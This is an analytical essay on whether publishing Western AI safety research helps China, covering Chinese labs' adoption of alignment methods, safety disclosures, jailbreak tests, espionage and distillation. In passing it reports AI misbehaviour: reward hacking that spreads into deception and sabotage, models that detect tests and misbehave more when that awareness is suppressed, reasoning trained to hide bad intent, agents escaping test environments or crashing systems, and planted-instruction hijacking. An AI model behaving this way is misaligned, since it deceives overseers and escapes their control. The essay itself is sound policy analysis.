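Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing went into training it. It is easier to share because the check usually confirms something the developer already knows and does not improve the system. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly contain what all parties already know. Infrastructure is harder to share because a computing cluster bought for safety experiments can also train a harmful system. Evaluations are also harder to share because some depend on knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks,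 and because of the prompting techniques described above.

None of the ratings is higher than moderate, which offers supporters of publication some reassurance. But the ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out alignment methods, where the two objections are strongest.

The study is also about cooperation between rivals. Under a publication mandate, one country publishes and the other reads, which changes the risks. The danger of advancing capability everywhere still applies in full and may be greater, because partners in a joint project can keep their results private, while anyone can read published research.

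Like a joint project, publishing a safety finding could help a rival state more than the country that shares it, though the risk is only partly the same. The rival gets the results, but not the computers or daily contact with foreign engineers that a joint project might provide. However, the publishing country gets nothing in return and can't see what the rival does with the paper, whereas partners who share infrastructure have at least some chance of noticing misuse.

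Sensitive information is easier to protect in a publication than in a joint project, because a publisher can check every page before release, whereas an inspector in a data centre may happen to see how its security works. If the publisher misses something, though, it reaches criminals and terrorists as well as the rival state.

Most of the opportunities for harm in the study require access that someone reading a published finding does not have. For example, a partner might hide a backdoor (a secret way round a check) in software that both sides are building, or misuse shared computers. Publishing a weakness that nobody has fixed creates a different opportunity for harm, which the study's ratings do not cover.

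### When does published knowledge favour attackers?

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics cited a principle from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find so that others can defend against them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether this principle holds for AI research.

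Publishing a safety finding does little extra harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. The harm also depends on whether attackers can use the finding. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Publication helps defenders only if they did not already know about the problem and an effective defence exists that they can afford to put in place.

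The case for publishing software flaws is relatively strong because attackers can often find them unaided, and a programmer can usually write a repair within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been even worse, because that knowledge helps a country build a bomb and does almost nothing to help another country survive one.

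Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that AI research that could be misused is less like software flaws than the critics assumed. Many misuses exploit ordinary social habits, such as recognising a colleague by voice on the phone, that a software update can't fix.

The framework also predicts that groups with intermediate expertise, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone", gain most. A group with no expertise can't apply a finding, and a group as good as the people who made it would probably have found it too. Which groups fall in this zone depends on what the publication contains. An original idea helps strong laboratories that had just missed it, whereas working code helps weaker groups, since a strong laboratory could write its own. Leading Chinese developers would therefore gain most from ideas they had overlooked and comparatively little from code.

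Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence of a risky paper, that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. That makes sense for a mandate, which applies to the whole field. Supporters of a mandate can still argue that China would have discovered a finding itself, but not that another American company would have published it.

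### A training method and a safeguard weakness

*Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, describes an alignment method that makes a good test case. A model that has learned reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score in training, can go on to deceive its users or sabotage their work in unrelated tasks. Anthropic's researchers found that they could largely prevent this by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The model then did not learn to associate cheating with breaking rules in general. Developers could deal with the cheating itself through the instructions they give the model once it is deployed.

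Every laboratory that trains models by rewarding success will run into cheating, but this remedy is so counterintuitive that some might take a long time to try it on their own. A leading Chinese developer could certainly use it, because it mainly changes what the model is told in training. An American company could not install any defence that would stop a Chinese model from behaving better. If a better Chinese model counts as a harm, the method is a poor candidate for publication.

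It is less clear whether this counts as a harm. The framework deals with deliberate misuse, and a developer that stops its own model from sabotaging its work is not attacking anyone. An appendix suggests extending the framework to accidents, where the method mostly helps. Any threat would be indirect, arising only if the rival later put its more dependable model to hostile use.

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that makes a deployed American model answer questions it should refuse. Others are likely to discover it independently, because anyone with an account can experiment and an intelligence service can pay people to do so all day. Using the finding takes no skill, so publication would help amateurs and criminals more than it would help China. But a defence may well exist. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can add a filter that protects every user at once. After that,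 the published description is mainly useful to other developers whose models have the same flaw.

Until a flaw is repaired, attackers can use the published method to exploit it, and the repair may not work completely. A filter that catches one wording can miss another, and nobody can update every copy of a model whose weights are public.

The two findings therefore call for different treatment. Waiting a few weeks before publishing a fixable weakness removes much of the danger, because the weakness loses most of its value to attackers once the developer fixes it. The same delay barely reduces what a rival gains from an alignment method, which stays useful for as long as developers train models in roughly the same way.

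### Does alignment make military AI usable?

Defence analysts support one half of the reliability argument, that armed forces will need models they can trust. CNAS argues that lack of ability has been the main limit on military AI and that lack of trust will replace it. Today, an AI system that analyses intelligence sees only some of the data, and one that helps plan operations has no authority to carry them out. Loosening these restrictions would make the systems much more useful, but only if commanders were confident about how they would behave. CNAS concludes that the decisive edge will belong to whoever can field reliable systems. It also reports that China's armed forces want language models throughout their command and intelligence systems.

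The other half of the argument, that published findings would supply the missing trust, has weaker evidence behind it. Armed forces may deploy AI systems before they trust them. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 accepts imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. If Chinese commanders think the same way, withholding alignment methods would leave them with less reliable systems but might not stop them from using those systems.

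Civilian methods also suit military needs only partly. Developers have mostly tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless, whereas an army needs a system that keeps secrets, deceives an enemy and uses force on orders from someone with authority. CNAS considers building such a system a meaningfully harder problem. A Chinese laboratory could adapt a published technique to military goals, but it would have to work out much of the solution itself.

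Published safety research also doesn't offer a finished solution that a rival could use. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs more than 80% of the time of recognising that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. Military planners in a rival state who read all the research on the subject would learn that a model can pass its tests and still fail in the field, which would give them little reason to deploy one.

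A rival state's military buyers would also learn what to avoid. CNAS warns that if government buyers reject models for showing signs of bad intent in their written reasoning, developers may turn to training that hides those signs, as happened in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. This advice is as useful to Chinese buyers as to American ones. To trust a model, a military needs evidence that it behaves well, so findings about how to test models may help military adoption as much as findings about how to train them.

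### Threat or relief?

Americans should worry about a safety finding that makes a Chinese weapon more reliable only if the failures it prevents would have helped the United States. In 1991 a software error caused an American Patriot battery to fail to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Failures like that help the enemy, so an American finding that prevented them in a Chinese air-defence system would endanger American pilots in a war. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake. Both governments would want to prevent a Chinese system from making that kind of mistake in peacetime and hitting an American patrol plane.

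The second type of failure matters more as the stakes rise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition could push states to let AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and that a weaker state losing ground might be especially tempted. They also fear that people could lose control of an AI system far more intelligent than themselves. The consequences would reach beyond the country that built it. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that classifying a better alignment method would give the United States a temporary edge while its rivals carried on with less safe methods.

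Making models more reliable can also create danger. A government that trusts its models will probably give them more authority, so their failures may become rarer but more harmful. A rival's improved safety would therefore be only partly reassuring.

Barnett and Scher write that openly available training techniques will help other nations catch up with the United States, but they also list sharing safety research among the ways to make nations race less. A single technique can have both effects. In the 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the bomb. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses the same precedent but cautions that AI safety technology is often dual-use,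 with both protective and harmful applications. A training method that stops a model from escalating a crisis by mistake may also make it a better weapon, and the country that publishes the method cannot control which of these benefits its rival gets.

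## What have Chinese developers taken from published Western alignment work?

Chinese developers usually publish a technical report with a major model, describing how they trained it and citing the papers they drew on. Outsiders can therefore check which Western alignment methods they adopted and why. Five companies publish especially useful reports: DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM), and MiniMax. A citation proves only that the researchers knew a paper and chose to credit it, not that they needed it.

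### RLHF and a cheaper substitute

In the first Qwen report, from September 2023, Alibaba's researchers closely followed OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe. They borrowed from Anthropic an extra stage of training for the reward model, the part of RLHF that predicts which answers people prefer. They also tried mixing in some of the original training text, OpenAI's remedy for the alignment tax. Human judges preferred the result to a version trained only on examples. Z.ai also reported a gain in 2024, when the RLHF version of its chatbot won about 15% more comparisons on Chinese-language tasks than the version without it. Both companies used these methods mainly to make their assistants more helpful.

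DeepSeek scored answers from its V2 model, released in May 2024, with one reward model for helpfulness, another for safety and a set of fixed rules, and trained V2 on the weighted sum. It found that V2 became much better at open-ended conversation but worse on some standard tests. DeepSeek called this side effect the "alignment tax", citing Ouyang and colleagues, who had measured it at OpenAI in 2022.

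RLHF is awkward to run because it involves training a reward model and then a delicate round of reinforcement learning. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips both. It trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by reducing this quantity:

loss = −log *σ*( *β* × [ log(*p*(good) / *p*₀(good)) − log(*p*(bad) / *p*₀(bad)) ] )

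Here *p* is the probability that the model gives an answer, *p*₀ is that probability before this training, and *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to where it started.

DeepSeek used DPO in its first large language model, in January 2024, with preference pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's open-ended answers improved, while its scores on standard tests barely changed. Alibaba adopted DPO for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, as did MiniMax for its January 2025 model. Requiring frontier developers to publish their safety research would not have changed this, because DPO came from university researchers who would have published it anyway.

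### Constitutional AI, with other constitutions

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, has spread just as widely, but its purpose has shifted. Alibaba stayed fairly close to the original. For Qwen2, in 2024, it wrote principles about safety and values, had models produce answers that followed or broke them, and trained on both. MiniMax credited Anthropic's paper for the harmlessness part of its scoring system, which also covered appropriate content and compliance with the law.

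DeepSeek credited the same paper for a different use. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, voted on the quality of its own answers to questions that could not be checked automatically, and DeepSeek trained it on the votes. The researchers reported a marked improvement in "subjective evaluations", which test how good an open-ended answer seems to a judge, so the gain was in product quality.

Moonshot went further in the same direction with Kimi K2 in July 2025. When a task had no single correct answer, K2 compared pairs of its own answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as clarity and conversational fluency. Another rule barred it from opening with praise for the user. Moonshot warned that this grading might favour confident answers even to ambiguous questions, which is a safety drawback. DeepSeek gave each general prompt its own rubric in V3.2, released in December 2025.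 Z.ai's February 2026 report on GLM-5 describes scores for basic correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on particular tasks. Rubrics resemble Constitutional AI, but Western companies were also developing rubrics at the time, so it is hard to say who learned from whom.

"Compliance with the law" covers more in China than in California. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that most new public-facing models must be registered with the government and pass a battery of tests, and that officials worry about what a chatbot might tell users about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. A national standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". To meet the standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

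A developer can meet that standard with the same training methods that teach a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes. Most technical reports don't specify how much of the safety training was about politics. Alibaba was more open than most in September 2025, when it released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that screen prompts and answers. Its categories include "politically sensitive topics" alongside violence and self-harm.

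Some of the safety training was clearly meant to prevent serious harm. DeepSeek trained its first chat model on about 1.5 million examples, 300,000 of which concerned safety. For R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Moonshot had one model invent attacks on Kimi K2 while another judged whether K2's replies were harmful. Google DeepMind researchers had published a similar idea in 2022.

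By 2026 the companies were writing more about agents. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in a June paper that reward hacking inevitably results from training hard towards an imperfect objective, according to *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Colville found that Chinese technical papers describe agents exploiting network access and in some cases crashing internal systems, but none describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment.

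### What came back

Americans have so far received a lot in return for publishing, without any treaty or law requiring it. The national-security objection assumes they would get nothing.

DeepSeek's most influential contribution is a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it published in February 2024. Ordinary RLHF uses an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017, PPO, which needs an extra model to estimate how well the main model should be expected to do. GRPO drops the extra model. It generates a group of answers to the same question and judges each one against the others:

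advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to repeat the right one. DeepSeek used GRPO to raise a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%, and later to train R1. NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and the French company Mistral have since used or adapted it.

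GRPO is also the strongest example for the claim that alignment research helped Chinese capability. Work on RLHF gave developers practice in applying reinforcement learning to language models, and GRPO simplifies PPO, the algorithm most of them used. But PPO was a general-purpose algorithm that developers could have found without reading a safety paper.

Safe RLHF, which Peking University researchers published in October 2023, is a safety method in its own right. Ordinary RLHF forces people to trade helpfulness against harm in their heads when they choose between answers. The Peking researchers asked about each separately and trained two models, one to predict helpfulness and one to predict harm. They then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. In effect the chatbot maximises

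helpfulness − *λ* × harm

where *λ* rises automatically while the chatbot is too harmful and falls when it is well inside the limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. They had started from Alpaca, a Stanford model built on Meta's Llama.

Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the research group Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months. Monthly output rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a later Concordia report cited by a Bloomberg columnist in The Korea Times (*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*). Concordia's *AI Safety in China #23* describes recent work on the risk that agents copy themselves and on defences against people who retrain a model to do harm. These counts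 don't measure quality, and output may have grown just as fast elsewhere.

Some Chinese safety research overlaps with Western research. In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, and its findings were similar to those of Western laboratories, according to the newsletter Import AI. Western researchers also run experiments on Chinese models, because they can download the weights. In 2025 one group showed that training GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write insecure code could make them malicious in unrelated conversations.

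This may become harder, because on 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls that would require a licence to send frontier model weights, source code and some training technology abroad. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville says it is unclear whether the licences would be a formality or a real means of control.

### Few published test results

Chinese developers have been much slower to publish safety test results than to adopt training methods. Two groups have counted such disclosures, and their figures differ less than they appear to.

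| | SemiAnalysis | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Individual model releases | Developers |
| Sample | 857 releases by nine companies | Ten leading developers |
| Period | 2021 to 15 September 2026 | The year before its 2026 report |
| What qualifies | A specific safety result for that named model | Safety results published with any release |
| Finding | 31 releases (3.6%), nine of them at or before launch | Five developers |

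The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases. The firm counted results on matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy and dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the study, adds that the total includes 116 research models and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions.

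If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes safety results only for the largest, SemiAnalysis counts one disclosure in ten, while Concordia counts the company as disclosing. The 3.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Chinese flagship models come with safety results. It also doesn't measure private testing, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. DeepSeek, for example, says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks.

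SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but a fair count would also include every small and experimental model that Google and Meta have released since 2021. The American figure would probably be higher than 3.6% but might still be low.

The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding is harder to attribute to the firm's counting method. Anthropic and OpenAI routinely report on all three risks when they release a flagship model.

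Chinese law gives developers little reason to publish. SemiAnalysis found that binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. Colville notes that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Publishing can also bring trouble. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, saying all of them were already public. It later took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases.

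These figures change how the two objections apply. Chinese companies readily adopted training methods, which current American laws let developers keep secret, but have been slow to imitate the frameworks and test summaries that those laws do cover. They can still learn from other people's reports. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes how OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack and the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research were both published in Chinese translation and covered by the science ministry's newspaper. The investigators evidently wanted Chinese readers to know how the agents had escaped.

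### Frameworks and promises

Chinese companies have also made promises modelled on Western ones. In May 2024, Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Each company promised to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would respond to them. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments in December 2024 that included some similar measures, such as testing models with simulated attacks.

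A year after that, Zhipu (by then Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all lacked a public safety framework, according to a comparison of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Asia Financial covered the comparison in *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. All three got grades in the D range. No company did better than a C, and the reviewers praised China's binding rules on incident reporting and the labelling of AI content. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the institute credited five American developers with publishing or updating fuller frameworks, but said the frameworks had "weak teeth".

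In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, rather than one of the big companies, published the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework. It sets "red lines", which a model must never cross, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar structure, with capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. The laboratory tested models against the red and yellow lines and found that none had crossed a red one.

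Official documents have moved in the same direction. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, warns of models that acquire resources without permission, deceive evaluators or hide what they can do. Western safety researchers had written about these behaviours for years, though incidents in American laboratories probably did as much to persuade Chinese officials as any paper. The framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capability. The network that China set up in 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American testing institutes did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

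Two companies have recently gone further. In mid-2026 Z.ai announced a large investment in interpretability and released GLM-5.3 in stages, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counts these among the most significant frontier safety moves by a Chinese developer so far. *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (The News International) reported that ByteDance's research unit set up an "Alignment and Preparedness" team in October and began recruiting ten researchers for it. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's term for work on catastrophic risks. ByteDance said the team would get computing resources comparable to those of its model-building teams, though outsiders will struggle to check this.

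### How well do the models resist misuse?

Early independent tests did not show that published alignment work had made Chinese models safe. In January 2025 the American company Cisco used an automated jailbreak to try 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek-R1, and every one worked. The success rate was 96% on Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, and 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview. Meta had access to all the published Western research and its model did hardly better than DeepSeek's, so reading the research was evidently not enough to make a model safe.

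The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. As an agent, it was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in its tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, which suggests that their political training had worked better than their training against misuse.

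DeepSeek's own figures showed a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek said a separate "risk control system" dealt with this. Within about five minutes, however, testers at the China Media Project got R1 to give instructions for making anthrax and napalm, partly through DeepSeek's own website.

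By late 2025 Chinese models differed widely. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing, measured how often each model withstood jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives the scores:

| Model | Jailbreaks withstood |
|---|---|
| Claude | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97% |
| DeepSeek | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 42% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 32% |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring Chinese models is larger than the gap between the best Chinese model and the best American one. Two of Alibaba's models differ by 52 points, even though their developers presumably had access to the same papers. The time and effort spent on a particular model seem to matter more than access to the research.

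The most detailed recent test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). To measure hijacking, CAISI had models work in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It used four malicious tasks and, for each model, the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to write new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

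GLM-5.2's resistance to misuse was less consistent. CAISI made 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them either way. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a known software flaw without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

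The comparison somewhat favours the American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its service, whereas the American models had their companies' filters switched on. But anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets exactly what CAISI tested, and can then alter the weights to stop it from refusing requests.

Chinese testers have found problems too. In July 2025 CAICT, a state-backed research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, placing one in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk, according to ChinAI. More recently, Fangcun AI, a Chinese company that sells safety services, found DeepSeek 4.1 much safer than its predecessors and close to leading closed models in several areas, although it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over the restrictions it had been given. The state-run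 newspaper Global Times reported the result in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*.

Agents remain a weak point. Researchers said Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. American models had done much the same.

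### Capability, safety or sales?

The adoption record mostly supports the view that Western alignment papers helped Chinese companies make products people like. The companies described RLHF, DPO and model-written feedback in detail, and reported that their models conversed better or that human judges preferred them more often. Where they also ran standard tests, scores stayed about the same or fell. This does little to reassure people worried about spillover, since revenue from a popular chatbot can fund capability research.

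There is less evidence that Western alignment work directly made Chinese models more capable. DeepSeek's big advance in reasoning came from training on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. Experience with RLHF probably helped indirectly, but nobody has measured how much.

There is some evidence of better safety, but it came late. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek 4.1 seem clearly better protected than R1 was. Their developers could have made these improvements by reading Western papers, doing their own research or responding to Chinese regulators. They could also have used distillation, since a model trained on the answers of a cautious American model may learn to refuse some of the same requests.

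It is equally hard to say what would have happened without the safety papers. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it described its version of RLHF at length, including its separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. If OpenAI had kept InstructGPT secret, Chinese developers could still have learned the method from Meta, at most about 16 months later.

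Alibaba and others publish the weights of some models before alignment training, so a university could gather better evidence by training copies of one of these models on the same data, with and without a borrowed method. It could then test the copies for peak ability, appeal to users and resistance to misuse. If only appeal to users rose, the method would mainly be a product feature. The experiment would show what the method does, but not how long a Chinese developer would have needed to invent it.

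Another approach is to track whether Chinese companies adopt published safety methods that cost money and don't make a product more appealing, such as Anthropic's classifiers against dangerous answers. A company that voluntarily installed something similar against biological weapons would be using Western research for safety, while one that ignored such methods but quickly adopted anything that improved its chatbot would be using it for sales. Researchers may not have long to observe this, because China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Once it applies, companies will have to adopt some safeguards regardless of what they would have chosen.

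## Does laboratory secrecy keep safety findings from rival states?

The national-security objection assumes that an unpublished finding stays with the company that made it. If a Chinese developer would get the finding within a few months anyway, by stealing it, hiring someone who knows it or working it out, then publication only gives that developer the finding a few months sooner. Nobody can directly measure how long American secrets last, because successful espionage often goes undetected. Several leaks are well documented, but most did not involve safety research.

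### Spies and insiders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the most thoroughly documented theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While working at Google, he was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google identity card to make it look as though he was at the office.

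In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but the judge threw out the espionage counts in August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found too little evidence that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing.

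An insider at Google copied secrets for almost a year. The files described the company's chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. They would help someone build a training cluster but had nothing to do with making a model safe.

An intrusion at OpenAI exposed information closer to what a research paper contains. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and took details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, warned the board afterwards that the company was doing too little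 to stop China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his account of its security.

Some people think China has already taken much more. Arnold (2025), *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including model weights and architectures. That judgment is hard to assess without Gladstone's evidence. Even if it is right, Chinese intelligence may not share those secrets with the engineers at DeepSeek, who can read any published paper.

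None of these cases shows that anyone has stolen safety research. Thieves may prefer chip designs, and they have little reason to steal what developers often publish. But the public learned of the OpenAI intrusion more than a year after it happened, and only because a newspaper found out, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

### Staff who move or talk

Although it is a crime for researchers to take a developer's files, they can legally move to another company. California, where most of the large American developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law protects particular secrets but leaves people free to use their general skill and experience, and the two are hard to separate in research. Someone who has spent a year learning that a training method fails will still know that at the next company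 and will not waste time on it.

Chinese companies recruit from American laboratories. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, in early 2025 to lead basic research in its AI unit. In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. These were ordinary career moves, and neither man needed to bring confidential information to be valuable, because experienced researchers know which problems are worth working on and which results to distrust.

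Researchers also talk to each other. One former OpenAI employee has said informally that breakthroughs tend to spread among people at different companies. That probably helps laboratories in the same city much more than those in Beijing or Hangzhou, so a safety method may spread through San Francisco by word of mouth long before it reaches China.

### Distillation

A rival can distil a model without any inside access. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

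| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accounts reached it through resellers. The company said it had traced some of the traffic by matching technical records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

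In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list and said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

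At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot as well. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that on 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests, from more than 4,000 users, designed to make a model reveal reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. OpenAI eventually found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts, and shut the campaign down by 28 July. It believed that a core group was associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to the same group. It also said that nobody had hacked its systems. The campaign could have contributed only a little to Kimi K3, because most of the reported traffic came after Moonshot released that model on 16 July.

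China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Boston 25 News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. In July the ministry had gone further, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

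Chinese developers almost certainly use the outputs of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and many describe the practice openly. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. People disagree about how much this matters. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one cause among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The accusers are also not neutral. Anthropic, for example, used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

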